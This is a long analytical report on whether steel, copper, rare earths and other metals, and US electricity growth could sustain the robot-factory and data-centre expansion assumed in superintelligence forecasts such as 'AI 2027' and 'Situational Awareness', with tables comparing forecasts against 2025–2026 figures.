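The world's steel mills could make about 2.5 billion tonnes a year, roughly 650 million more than they made in 2025. Much of the surplus is in China, where demand from construction has fallen. In the robots-only count, the robots and their factory buildings would take a little over 2 million tonnes of steel in 2029, even if the robots were made entirely of steel. Doubling every year, that demand would fit within today's idle capacity until the end of 2037.

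In the whole-economy count, the same surplus matters much less. Using it would raise world output by about 35 per cent, or 0.43 doublings, of the 4.2 doublings needed for the stock to double yearly. That would save five months if output doubled every year, and about a year and a half at China's pace of 2000 to 2007. Some of the surplus is also not readily usable, because it is in old plants that would need repairs or that are far from cheap ore and coal.

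Cement has similar spare capacity. Chinese output has fallen by about a third since 2014, so many kilns now stand idle for part of the year. Aluminium has very little, because the Chinese government caps smelting capacity at about 45 million tonnes a year and production has reached that cap. Most of the idle smelters in Europe and the United States closed because their electricity was too expensive, and they would need cheaper power to reopen.

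## Copper, rare earths and other scarce metals

Producing more copper requires more mines, because copper mining has no idle capacity like that in steel and cement. Mines produced 23 million tonnes in 2025, the same as in 2024, although the price passed $12,000 a tonne for the first time in December 2025 and $14,000 in May 2026. Smelters, in contrast, have more capacity than they can use. Miners normally pay them a fee for each tonne of concentrate (crushed and enriched ore), but the benchmark fee for 2026 is zero, the lowest ever agreed. *Acid test* (2026), a Mining.com article on the International Energy Agency's latest minerals outlook, reports that smelters outside China run at less than 70 per cent of capacity.

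### How fast copper mining has grown

Mines produced about 1.4 million tonnes of copper in 1925 and now produce 23 million, an increase of about 16-fold in a century. Output has therefore doubled every 25 years on average, or grown 2.8 per cent a year. This rate is consistent with Binder's total of 800 million tonnes ever mined. When output grows exponentially, the sum of all past output equals the latest year's output divided by the growth rate, and 23 million divided by 0.028 is about 820 million tonnes.

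The estimate that one doubling of the capital stock needs 35 years of copper output depends on Binder's assumption that nearly all the copper mined since 1900 is still in use. The copper industry usually puts the share at about two-thirds, which would reduce the requirement to 23 years. To supply that in a single year, output would have to double 4.5 times instead of 5.1.

Mines would expand during those years, so the table shows how long they would take to produce 800 million tonnes at several growth rates, starting from 2025 output.

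| Continuous growth of mine output | Precedent | Years to mine 800 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Copper, 2024–2025 | 35 |
| 2.8% a year | Copper, 1925–2025 | 24 |
| 12% a year | Lithium, 1994–2025 | 13 |
| 43% a year | American aluminium, 1939–1943 | 6.4 |
| 69% a year (doubling every year) | None | 4.7 |

Even if mine output doubled every year, the first doubling of the copper stock would take almost five years, because output starts small compared with the stock. Later doublings would take about a year each, if there were enough ore.

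Chile, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Peru mined about half of the world's copper in 2025. The ten largest mines produced 4.9 million tonnes, over a fifth of the total, according to The Northern Miner's *RANKED* (2026), and many of them have operated for decades. Accidents at a few sites can therefore offset a year's growth in copper supply. Disruptions in 2025 reduced output by 1.5 million tonnes, more than 6 per cent of mined supply. The Grasberg mine in Indonesia, where a mudflow killed workers in September 2025, is unlikely to return to full production until 2028.

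### Copper per megawatt

Data centres, solar farms and power grids all need a lot of copper. Industry estimates for data centres range from about 20 to 40 tonnes per megawatt (MW), and 27 is the most widely quoted figure. Solar farms need about 3 to 5 tonnes per MW of nameplate capacity. Since panels average about 11 per cent of their nameplate output, this is 27 to 45 tonnes per MW of average output.

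The copper needed for grids is harder to estimate because it depends on the distance, the voltage and how many of the lines are aluminium. World electricity demand averaged about 3,600 GW in 2025. If 530 to 800 million tonnes of copper are in use and a fifth of that is in power lines, cables and transformers, the grid contains roughly 29 to 44 tonnes per MW of average load.

| Use | Copper per MW | Copper for a constant 100 GW load |
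|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 20–40 tonnes | 2–4 million tonnes |
| Solar farm | 3–5 tonnes per MW of nameplate capacity | 2.7–4.5 million tonnes |
| Grid | 29–44 tonnes per MW of average load | 2.9–4.4 million tonnes |

In total, 100 GW of solar-powered data centres would take 8 to 13 million tonnes of copper, not counting batteries. That is between a third and just over half of what mines produced in 2025. Data centres with their own gas plants next door would need much less, since they could do without the panels and most of the grid.

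CRU estimates that a humanoid robot contains 4 to 8 kg of copper. Even if robot production doubled every year, the copper in each year's new robots would not equal annual mine output until 2037 or 2038. But each robot also draws about 1 kW, and supplying that power from solar panels and the grid would require another 56 to 89 kg of copper per robot, roughly ten times as much as the robot itself contains.

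Including the panels and grid, the 12 million robots built each year at the start of the reference case would need 0.7 to 1.2 million tonnes of copper, or 3 to 5 per cent of mine output. If supply grows 2.8 per cent a year, the crossing-time formula implies that robots would need all of it by some point between mid-2033 and early 2034. Competition with other users would begin almost at once, because the first doubling of robot production would raise copper demand by more than mine output normally grows in a year.

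### Forecasts of a copper shortage

Analysts expect a copper shortage even without a robot economy. S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) forecasts that demand will rise from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040 and exceed supply by 10 million tonnes unless supply expands meaningfully. Demand would grow by 2.7 per cent a year, almost exactly the average growth rate of mine output over the past century. The gap would remain even if recycling of old copper more than doubled to 10 million tonnes, as S&P Global's *Copper supply gap to widen 24% by 2040 as electrification accelerates* (2026) forecasts.

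Mining companies including BHP, Rio Tinto and Freeport-McMoRan supported the study, along with Google and the commodity trader Trafigura. Warnings of shortage help mining companies argue for faster permits. The International Energy Agency, however, projects a gap of similar size, with existing and planned mines supplying about 25 per cent less copper than the world needs in 2035. A year earlier it projected a 30 per cent gap, which has narrowed mostly because of new projects in Africa.

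In both forecasts, the mines now planned are too few even for ordinary growth. A shortage would not necessarily force factories to close, because copper's price would rise, some buyers would use less and investors would develop more mines. S&P Global treats humanoid robots as a possible extra source of demand and cites projections for 2040 that range from tens of millions of robots to a billion or more. The reference case passes a billion in late 2034.

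### Falling ore grades and the mineralogical barrier

Ore grade is the share of the rock that is metal. Copper ore averaged about 2 per cent in 1900 and averages about 0.5 per cent today, so miners now process about 200 tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper instead of 50. At Chilean mines, grades fell by 25 per cent between 2003 and 2013 while energy use rose by 46 per cent, although part of that rise came from higher output.

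Binder assumes that the cost of digging, crushing and concentrating ore is inversely proportional to its grade, so halving the grade doubles the cost. Smelting costs stay the same, because mills turn both rich and poor ores into a concentrate of about 30 per cent copper. One of the two studies he cites covers the whole chain from ore to metal and finds that halving the grade raises energy use by only about 50 per cent. The other covers only mining and milling and finds a steeper rise than he assumes, because mills have to grind poorer ore more finely.

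He then estimates how far grades would fall as the economy grew, using curves that show how much copper exists in ore of each quality. Miners would have to use ore with as little as 0.37 per cent copper in an economy twice today's size, 0.25 per cent at five times and 0.15 per cent at ten times. Dividing 0.5 by each of these grades gives the copper multipliers in the table, which show how much more mining equipment each tonne of metal would need.

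| Metal | Economy twice as large | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Rare earths (for dysprosium) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

At some point, costs would rise much faster than these multipliers suggest. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals such as copper occur in two forms. In ore, copper forms separate mineral grains, which a mill can free by crushing the rock and float off in a bath of water and chemicals. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of other minerals, so a plant would have to break down the whole rock chemically. Skinner called the gap between them the mineralogical barrier. For copper it probably lies near a grade of 0.1 per cent, and crossing it would multiply the energy needed by an estimated 100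 to 1,000. Iron and aluminium have no such barrier, because they are abundant in ordinary rock.

The multiplier for a tenfold economy is therefore the least reliable. It is based on an ore grade of 0.15 per cent, which is below the 0.2 per cent that Binder gives as the practical limit of conventional milling, and he writes that smooth extrapolation probably breaks down there. There may also be too little ore, since the third doubling of the copper stock would already exhaust all identified and undiscovered resources. The USGS estimate of those resources covers only deposits within a kilometre or two of the surface, so deeper ore might make up the shortfall, at a higher cost.

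Before that point, higher mining costs would hardly slow growth, because mining is a small part of the economy. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed five times as much equipment per tonne, Binder's growth rate would fall from 0.788 to 0.780 a year. If they needed 20 times as much, it would fall to 0.751.

### Why cheap ore does not make mines fast

Binder's multipliers measure how much equipment a mine needs, not how long it takes to open. The International Energy Agency puts the average time from discovery to production at about 17 years. At that pace, a deposit discovered in 2028 would start producing in 2045, a decade after the reference case ends. Copper supply can therefore stay almost fixed for years even when ore is plentiful and cheap to extract.

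Much of the 17 years goes into exploration, engineering studies, permits and finance, all of which superintelligent planners could plausibly shorten. Today's reserves would cover the first doubling of the copper stock, so only later doublings would need new discoveries. These have become rare, however, and only 5 per cent of the copper deposits found in the past 35 years were discovered in the last decade.

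Mine construction alone takes several years. Crews strip away the rock above the ore or sink shafts, then build a mill, a power supply, a water supply and a place to store waste. If this takes three years and copper demand doubles every year, the mines under construction would need seven times the capacity of those in operation. For steel mills that take two years to build, the ratio would be three at the same growth rate. If robots could build a mine in one year, the mines under construction would need the same capacity as those in operation.

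Building mines early could solve the problem. Mines account for so little of the economy's capital that a robot economy could build far more of them than it needs at first, but it would have to start before it had many robots. A three-year mine project that finishes at the end of 2031 has to begin at the end of 2028, when the zones in *AI 2027* still depend on human workers. Companies could also expand existing mines, which skips some of the steps, although the capital cost of expansion has risen by 65 per cent since 2020.

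Mines also need inputs from other industries. More than 15 per cent of the world's newly mined copper comes from plants that dissolve it out of the ore with sulphuric acid, and in the Democratic Republic of the Congo the share is almost 45 per cent. The effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz in February 2026 cut off about half of the world's seaborne trade in sulphur, the raw material for the acid. China then banned exports of sulphuric acid from May until the end of the year. Some copper producers reportedly had only 30 to 60 days of sulphur or acid left. An automated economy would need to double its supply of such chemicals as it doubled its mines.

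### Aluminium as a substitute

Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. It has 61 per cent of copper's conductivity and about a third of its density, so an aluminium cable with the same resistance needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area but weighs half as much. Most overhead transmission lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones, which is acceptable in most factories but awkward in robot joints.

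Other materials can replace copper elsewhere. Flanagan lists optical fibre for telephone and data lines, plastic for water pipes, and titanium or steel for heat exchangers. In the United States, 42 per cent of copper goes into buildings, mostly as wiring and pipes, and much of that demand would disappear in an economy that builds few houses.

If aluminium replaced all 800 million tonnes of copper needed for one doubling of the capital stock, at half the weight, the robot economy would need 400 million tonnes of extra aluminium. That is 5.4 years of aluminium output at the 2025 rate, compared with 35 years of output for the copper. Smelting the aluminium would take about 6,000 TWh of electricity, almost a fifth of what the world used in 2025. Full replacement is unrealistic, but the calculation shows that substitution would replace most of the need for copper with a need for electricity. Smelters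 are also faster to build than mines, so a copper shortage is more likely to slow the first few years of growth than to stop it later.

### Magnets and the rare earths

Most humanoid robots move their joints with electric motors that contain strong permanent magnets. The magnets consist mainly of iron, boron and neodymium, one of 17 similar metals called the rare earths. Makers often add praseodymium, which is chemically similar to neodymium, and a little dysprosium or terbium, which keep the magnets from losing strength when hot.

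Argus Media estimates that each humanoid robot needs 3.5 to 4 kg of magnets, so 12 million robots would need 42,000 to 48,000 tonnes of magnets, about 30 per cent of which is rare earths. According to Binder, magnets for hot conditions contain 2 to 4 per cent dysprosium by weight. Magnet makers who use terbium instead need roughly half as much.

The USGS data sheet *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026) does not break down the 390,000 tonnes of rare earth oxides mined in 2025 by element, so the output figures in the table are rough, based on typical ore and industry estimates. They are in tonnes of metal, not oxide.

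| Metal | Needed for 12 million robots | World output | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neodymium and praseodymium | 11,000–13,000 tonnes | 67,000–84,000 tonnes | 13–20% |
| Dysprosium | 840–1,900 tonnes | 1,700–2,600 tonnes | 32–110% |
| Terbium, if it replaced dysprosium | 420–960 tonnes | 340–510 tonnes | 82–280% |

If rare earth output stayed at its 2025 level and robot production doubled every year, robots would need the entire supply of neodymium and praseodymium at some point in 2031. They would need all the dysprosium by the summer of 2030 at the latest, and at the high end of the range for dysprosium demand, there would be too little for even the first year's robots. Copper and steel are far less scarce if only demand from robots is counted.

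The dysprosium estimate may be too high. Engineers choose 2 to 4 per cent dysprosium for motors that get very hot, such as those in electric cars, and robot joints may run cooler. Manufacturers can also use much less dysprosium by diffusing it into the surface of a magnet instead of mixing it in throughout. At 1 per cent, 12 million robots would need about a fifth of world output, and the shortage would begin two years into the reference case instead of immediately. Some motors contain no rare earths. Ferrite magnets, the cheapest alternative, store about a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets, so motors that use them are larger and heavier.

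### Why dysprosium cannot be mined alone

Rare earths occur together, in proportions that depend on the deposit, so mining one of them means digging up the others too. Most dysprosium comes from ion-adsorption clays in southern China and Myanmar, where the metals cling loosely to clay particles. Even these clays contain far more of the other rare earths than dysprosium. Binder estimates that producing one tonne of dysprosium requires mining and processing 50 to 100 tonnes of rare earths in total.

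Mines produce more lanthanum and cerium than anyone needs, so in 2025 a kilogram of lanthanum oxide cost $1.00 and a kilogram of cerium oxide $1.71. A kilogram of dysprosium oxide cost $239 and a kilogram of terbium oxide $1,010, according to *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026). To double the world's dysprosium output, miners would have to process another 100,000 to 200,000 tonnes of rare earths, a quarter to a half of today's total, and would struggle to sell most of the extra material.

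Ordinary mining companies avoid this because the unwanted metals would push prices down further. A robot economy could ignore the market and stockpile or throw away whatever it didn't need, at little cost. A robot with 75 to 150 grams of dysprosium in its magnets contains $20 to $40 worth of it. Even with Binder's sevenfold multiplier for a tenfold economy, that would be less than $300, about 1 per cent of the price of a $30,000 robot.

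As with copper, the difficulty is expanding production quickly. Separating rare earths takes hundreds of chemical steps because the elements are chemically almost identical. Few companies outside China have experience with the heavier ones. At least five companies were building commercial heavy rare earth plants in the United States in 2025, but none had sustained commercial output. The American government lent $150 million to the owner of the Mountain Pass mine in California for a separation plant, and approved a $465 million loan to a Brazilian mine with clays rich in dysprosium and terbium.

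### China's export controls

China mined 270,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, 69 per cent of the world total, and refines an even larger share. In 2023 it banned the export of technology for processing and refining them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. The table lists the main controls on the metals themselves since then.

| Introduced | Control | Status in late November 2026 |
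|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027; exporters still need licences, and sales to the American military remain illegal |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force; some exporters hold general licences |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, for processing equipment and for some foreign goods with Chinese rare earths in them | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

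The October measures would have affected robots most widely. They applied to goods made anywhere in the world if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of the value (Tom's Hardware, *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, 2025). For a $30,000 robot the threshold would be $30, which is less than the price of its magnets. Foreign companies would have needed Beijing's permission to re-export such goods from third countries (O Povo, *China suspende controles de exportação sobre terras raras e minerais críticos*, 2025). After President Trump and President Xi met in South Korea, China suspended these rules for a year from November 2025. It has since extended the suspension by two months while the two governments negotiate (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

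In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund describes the extensions as a pause in the restrictions on the United States, not an end to the control system. The April 2025 rules support her reading. The American government said in November 2025 that general licences would in effect remove them, but USGS's *Yttrium* (2026) reports that they were still in force a month later.

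Licensing alone can cause severe shortages. Yttrium, which protects the turbine blades in gas power plants from heat, is one of the seven metals covered by the April rules. In 2026 Chinese exports of yttrium oxide were about 40% of their 2023–2024 average, and the price in Europe was about 125 times the price in China, according to UA.News' *China extends pause on rare-earth export restrictions* (2026), which relays a report by the energy news site OilPrice. The Australian company Lynas plans to start producing yttrium in Malaysia in 2028.

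If the United States and China build rival robot economies, under these controls the Chinese zones would have magnets from the start, while the American zones would need Chinese permission, a stockpile, or their own mines and separation plants. Such plants would have to be under construction well before 2028. A deal between the two governments would solve the problem faster than opening mines would.

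### Lithium, nickel, cobalt and gallium

The table gives approximate figures for four other metals. Nickel and cobalt output is for 2024, and lithium and gallium output is for the latest available year.

| Metal | Output per year | Reserves | Main producer | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | 290,000 tonnes | 30 million tonnes | Australia | Sodium in some batteries |
| Nickel | 3.7 million tonnes | 130 million tonnes | Indonesia, about 60% | Iron-phosphate batteries; other steel alloys |
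| Cobalt | 290,000 tonnes | 11 million tonnes | Democratic Republic of the Congo | Iron-phosphate batteries |
| Gallium | Under 1,000 tonnes | No estimate; a by-product of aluminium ore | China, nearly all | Silicon or silicon carbide in some chips |

Batteries for the electricity grid could cause a lithium shortage, but robots alone would need little. Even at a generous estimate of one kilogram each, 12 million robots would take 12,000 tonnes, or 4 per cent of output. Lithium mining has also expanded quickly, with world output rising 31 per cent in 2025 while consumption rose 20 per cent, according to USGS. Yet the International Energy Agency projects deficits through 2035, and strong demand for energy storage has more than doubled the price, as The Tribune's *Critical mineral concerns shift from meeting demand to securing supply chains* (2026) reports.

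Cobalt comes almost entirely from copper and nickel mines, so its output can't grow independently of theirs. Because of a recent Congolese export quota, supply is now projected to fall short of demand. But iron-phosphate batteries, which contain neither cobalt nor nickel, already have a large share of the market, so a cobalt shortage would be inconvenient but wouldn't limit industrial growth. Nickel matters more across the whole economy because stainless steel uses most of it. Only 1.7 per cent of nickel resources are in the richest tenth of deposits, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for iron and zinc, so miners can't rely on a few very good sites.

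Gallium is used in radar, fast chargers and some computer chips. Like dysprosium, it is a by-product of mining for other materials, but its raw material is much easier to obtain. Aluminium ore contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne, and the world mines about 450 million tonnes of that ore a year, so over 20 times as much gallium passes through aluminium refineries as the world extracts. Most refineries outside China have never installed the equipment to recover it. A robot economy that was already multiplying its aluminium output could add this equipment, but in the first year or two it would depend on Chinese exports or stocks.

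### Metals on the seabed

Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that robots could strip-mine the seabed when land-based mines run short. The best-known deposits are polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that lie loose on the ocean floor at depths of 4 to 6 km. Vehicles would vacuum them up and pump them to a ship, without drilling or blasting. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, covers about 4.5 million square kilometres and contains an estimated 21 billion tonnes of nodules.

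| Metal | In the zone's nodules | Reserves on land |
|---|---|---|
| Manganese | 5.95 billion tonnes | 1.7 billion tonnes |
| Nickel | 270 million tonnes | 130 million tonnes |
| Copper | 230 million tonnes | 980 million tonnes |
| Cobalt | 50 million tonnes | 11 million tonnes |

The nodules would roughly triple the supply of nickel and greatly increase that of cobalt, but they contain only ten years' worth of copper at the present rate of mining, which is less than a third of what doubling the capital stock once would require. Each square kilometre holds about 51 tonnes of copper on average, so robots would have to clear 450,000 square kilometres a year, an area the size of Sweden, to match the output of today's copper mines. Seabed mining could therefore relieve a nickel shortage in a fast-growing economy, but would do little to relieve a copper shortage.

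Nobody had mined the deep sea commercially as of 2025, mainly for legal reasons. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority controls minerals on the international seabed, but it has not finished its rules for mining. The United States never joined the convention. American companies can instead apply to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) under a 1980 US law, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's briefing *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026). In January 2026 NOAA merged the reviews for exploration and mining into one. Experts quoted in S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026) warn that companies with American licences could face expensive lawsuits over mining in international waters.

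The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, filed the first application under the merged procedure, covering about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* (2026). At the zone's average density, that area holds about as much nickel as the world mines in a year, but only as much copper as it mines in seven weeks. NOAA certified the exploration part of the application, and conservation groups sued over that decision on 30 September 2026. They argue that the agency withheld documents the public had a right to review, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)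 reports that the company said in November it expected NOAA to decide on both the licence and the permit by mid-December.

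## Data centre power against US electricity growth

In superintelligence scenarios, AI data centres need a lot of electricity years before robot factories need a lot of metal. The reference case's 52 million robots at the end of 2030 would use about 455 TWh a year. One well-known forecast includes a single 100 GW data centre running by about then, which would use almost twice as much. The electricity supply for these data centres also has to grow at its ordinary pace, because companies need the data centres to train the AI that is supposed to speed up construction.

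### The forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that forecast in 2024 in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of *Situational Awareness*, his series of essays about superintelligence. He extrapolated the computing power used for the largest training runs, which had been growing about threefold a year, and assumed 1 kW of power for each H100, the Nvidia chip that forecasters use as a unit of computing power.

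| Year (approximate) | Largest cluster, in H100 equivalents | Its power | All AI worldwide, as a share of US electricity production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | 1–2% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | 5% |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | 20% |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | 100% |

The last column covers data centres worldwide and uses American electricity production only for comparison. Aschenbrenner put that production at 4,250 TWh a year, so all AI in 2030 would draw about 485 GW around the clock.

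He expected power to limit AI sooner than chips would. Most advanced chips go into phones and other devices that sit idle for much of the day, while AI chips run near full power all the time. AI could therefore take over a large share of chip production and raise electricity demand long before chip factories ran short of capacity. He wondered when technology companies would start buying aluminium smelters for their power contracts. The electricity for a 100 GW cluster could smelt about 58 million tonnes of aluminium a year, nearly four-fifths of world output, so AI and the robot factories would compete for the same electricity.

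*AI 2027* has a similar starting point. In late 2025 its fictional company OpenBrain has a network of campuses drawing 2 GW, and Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the network to at least double during 2026. Fibre-optic cables join the campuses, so the company doesn't have to find all the power in one place. Dean (2025) gives the totals for AI data centres worldwide in *Compute Forecast*, the scenario's supplement on computing power.

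| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power for AI data centres | 5 GW | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

These totals double about every 13 months. Computing power doubles faster, about every 10 months, because newer chips do more work per watt. By December 2027 the leading company uses about 10 GW and the United States about 50 GW. Dean calculates that 50 GW is about 3.5 per cent of American generating capacity. But drawing 50 GW all year would use 438 TWh, or 10 per cent of what American power plants produced in 2025.

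### How the forecasts have done so far

Aschenbrenner's figure for 2026 was almost exactly right. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, as the largest AI data centre in November 2026. It had about 1,037 MW of IT power, which is the power for the computers, excluding cooling. Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW.

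Colossus 2 still has the most computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts it at 1.4 million H100 equivalents for 2026, compared with the one million Aschenbrenner assumed. Epoch AI also found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which matches the pace he assumed.

He was too pessimistic about efficiency. On these figures, Colossus 2 uses roughly 0.7 kW per H100 equivalent, not the 1 kW he assumed, so 100 million of them would need about 70 GW even if chips stopped improving. The difference matters more each year because he assumes in his table that electricity demand grows in proportion to computing power.

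His figures for 2028 and 2030 look much too high. To reach 10 GW by the end of 2028, the power of the largest site would have to double every seven or eight months. A 2025 Epoch AI study, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, extrapolated earlier trends and projected that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 GW in June 2030. Growing from New Carlisle's present size to 9 GW by then would take one doubling every 13 or 14 months, and a site that kept up that pace would reach 100 GW in 2034.

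Announced plans are closer to the slower trend. Meta said in 2025 that its Hyperion site in Louisiana would reach 2 GW by 2030 and could later grow to 5 GW. OpenAI's 10 GW programme is spread over several sites. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) lists more than 350 proposals since 2021 for campuses of over 100 MW. North America accounts for 80 per cent of the power in the 2025 proposals. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts that only 50 to 60 per cent of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years will open on time.

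The early figures in *AI 2027* have also been accurate so far. OpenAI's computing power rose from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries*. The 2025 figure is within 0.1 GW of the one for OpenBrain's network. To reach Dean's 10 GW for the leading company by the end of 2027, OpenAI would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year, slower than its recent threefold pace.

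Dean's national total of 50 GW for 2027 is more doubtful. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecasts that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, about half of Dean's figure. Goldman Sachs forecasts 66 GW for all American data centres that year, including those that run ordinary websites and company software. Dean's figure would leave only 16 GW of this for everything except AI, although Goldman Sachs puts total demand at 31 GW in 2025, when AI was much smaller.

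China looks further from matching the scenario. *AI 2027* gives the country's central AI site 2 million H100 equivalents in early 2027. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, or about 100,000 H100 equivalents. China would need about 20 sites of that size to match the scenario, though one site is weak evidence about a whole country.

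### World data centre use

Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, according to the International Energy Agency's report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Their use grew by 17 per cent that year, and the use of AI-focused data centres grew by 50 per cent. The agency projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 per cent of world electricity demand. That would be an average increase of 93 TWh a year, around a ninth of the growth in world demand in 2025.

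The market research firm Gartner (2026) gives a slightly lower total for 2025, 447 TWh, but expects faster growth, to 565 TWh in 2026. AI servers account for 31 per cent of the 2026 figure, or 175 TWh. Aschenbrenner's 5 per cent of American production would be 213 TWh, so his estimate was about a fifth too high, or less if Gartner counts the cooling for AI servers separately. Using 175 TWh in a year means drawing 20 GW on average. Dean's 29 GW is for a stock of chips that was still growing at the end of the year, and not all of them run at full power, so the two figures are roughly compatible.

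The forecasts diverge after that. Aschenbrenner forecasts that AI will use 850 TWh in 2028, almost as much as the International Energy Agency expects all data centres to use in 2030. His 2030 figure is about four and a half times the agency's. The agency thinks that shortages of chips, grid connections and equipment make very fast growth before 2030 less likely. For example, the shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need will probably last at least until the end of 2027. The agency thinks surprisingly fast growth is more plausible after 2030, once companies have invested in removing these bottlenecks.

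### American electricity generation since 1950

The table uses figures from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, with 2025 rounded.

| Year | Generation | Average growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 334 TWh | – |
| 1960 | 759 TWh | 8.6% |
| 1970 | 1,535 TWh | 7.3% |
| 1980 | 2,290 TWh | 4.1% |
| 1990 | 3,038 TWh | 2.9% |
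| 2000 | 3,802 TWh | 2.3% |
| 2010 | 4,125 TWh | 0.8% |
| 2020 | 4,010 TWh | −0.3% |
| 2025 | About 4,400 TWh | 1.9% |

In the 1950s and 1960s, US electricity generation doubled about every nine years. Households bought refrigerators and air conditioners, factories switched to electric machinery, and larger power plants made electricity cheaper, which encouraged people to use more. Growth then slowed in every decade. Between 2007 and 2021 it almost stopped, because heavy industry shrank as a share of the economy and more efficient lights and appliances offset population growth.

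*The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the reversal of this six-decade decline in growth to data centres. Generation rose by about 3 per cent in 2024 and about 2.5 per cent, or 110 TWh, in 2025. In January 2026 the EIA forecast that electricity use would grow by 1 per cent in 2026 and 3 per cent in 2027, which would complete the strongest four years of growth since 2000. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, projected in December 2025 that summer peak demand would rise by 224 GW over ten years. The AI systems Aschenbrenner projects would need more than twice that by 2030, though some of them would be abroad.

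### How many years of growth a cluster would take

A 100 GW cluster running all year uses 876 TWh, which is 20 per cent of American generation in 2025. At the present growth rate of 2.5 per cent a year, the country would need 7.4 years to add that much, or 2.6 years at the 1960s rate. Both figures assume that the cluster gets all the new electricity.

| Constant load | Where it appears | Energy per year | Share of US generation in 2025 | Time to add it at 2.5% a year | Time to add it at 7.3% a year |
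|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | Largest site in 2026 | 8.8 TWh | 0.2% | 1 month | 10 days |
| 10 GW | Leading company at the end of 2027 (Dean); largest cluster in about 2028 (Situational Awareness) | 88 TWh | 2% | 10 months | 3 months |
| 50 GW | All American AI at the end of 2027 (Dean) | 438 TWh | 10% | 3.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 GW | Largest cluster in about 2030 (Situational Awareness) | 876 TWh | 20% | 7.4 years | 2.6 years |
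| 485 GW | All AI worldwide in about 2030 (Situational Awareness) | 4,250 TWh | 97% | 27 years | 10 years |

The US electricity system is much larger now, so growing at the 1960s rate of 7.3 per cent would mean adding about 320 TWh in the first year, four times the average yearly increase of that decade. Annual generation rose by 776 TWh over the whole of the 1960s, less than one 100 GW cluster would use in a year.

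China has more experience with additions of this size. Its electricity use rose by roughly 500 TWh in 2025, and at that rate it adds the equivalent of a 100 GW load in less than two years. The 4 GW that the Chinese site in *AI 2027* draws during 2027 would equal less than a month of that growth. In these scenarios China is therefore short mainly of chips, while electricity shortages mainly affect the United States.

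### What slows a connection

A developer who wants grid power for a data centre sends a request to the local utility. Engineers then simulate the grid with the new load, including what would happen if a major line or power plant failed, and list the equipment the utility has to add. New power plants go through a similar study before they can connect, so delays in either process can hold up a project.

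At the end of 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,300 GW of proposed power plants and batteries waiting to connect to US grids, nearly twice the capacity of all existing American plants. Plants that opened in 2023 had typically waited almost five years, compared with less than two for those that opened in 2008. By late 2025 the Texas grid operator also had connection requests from large new electricity users totalling more than 200 GW, over twice the highest demand it had ever served.

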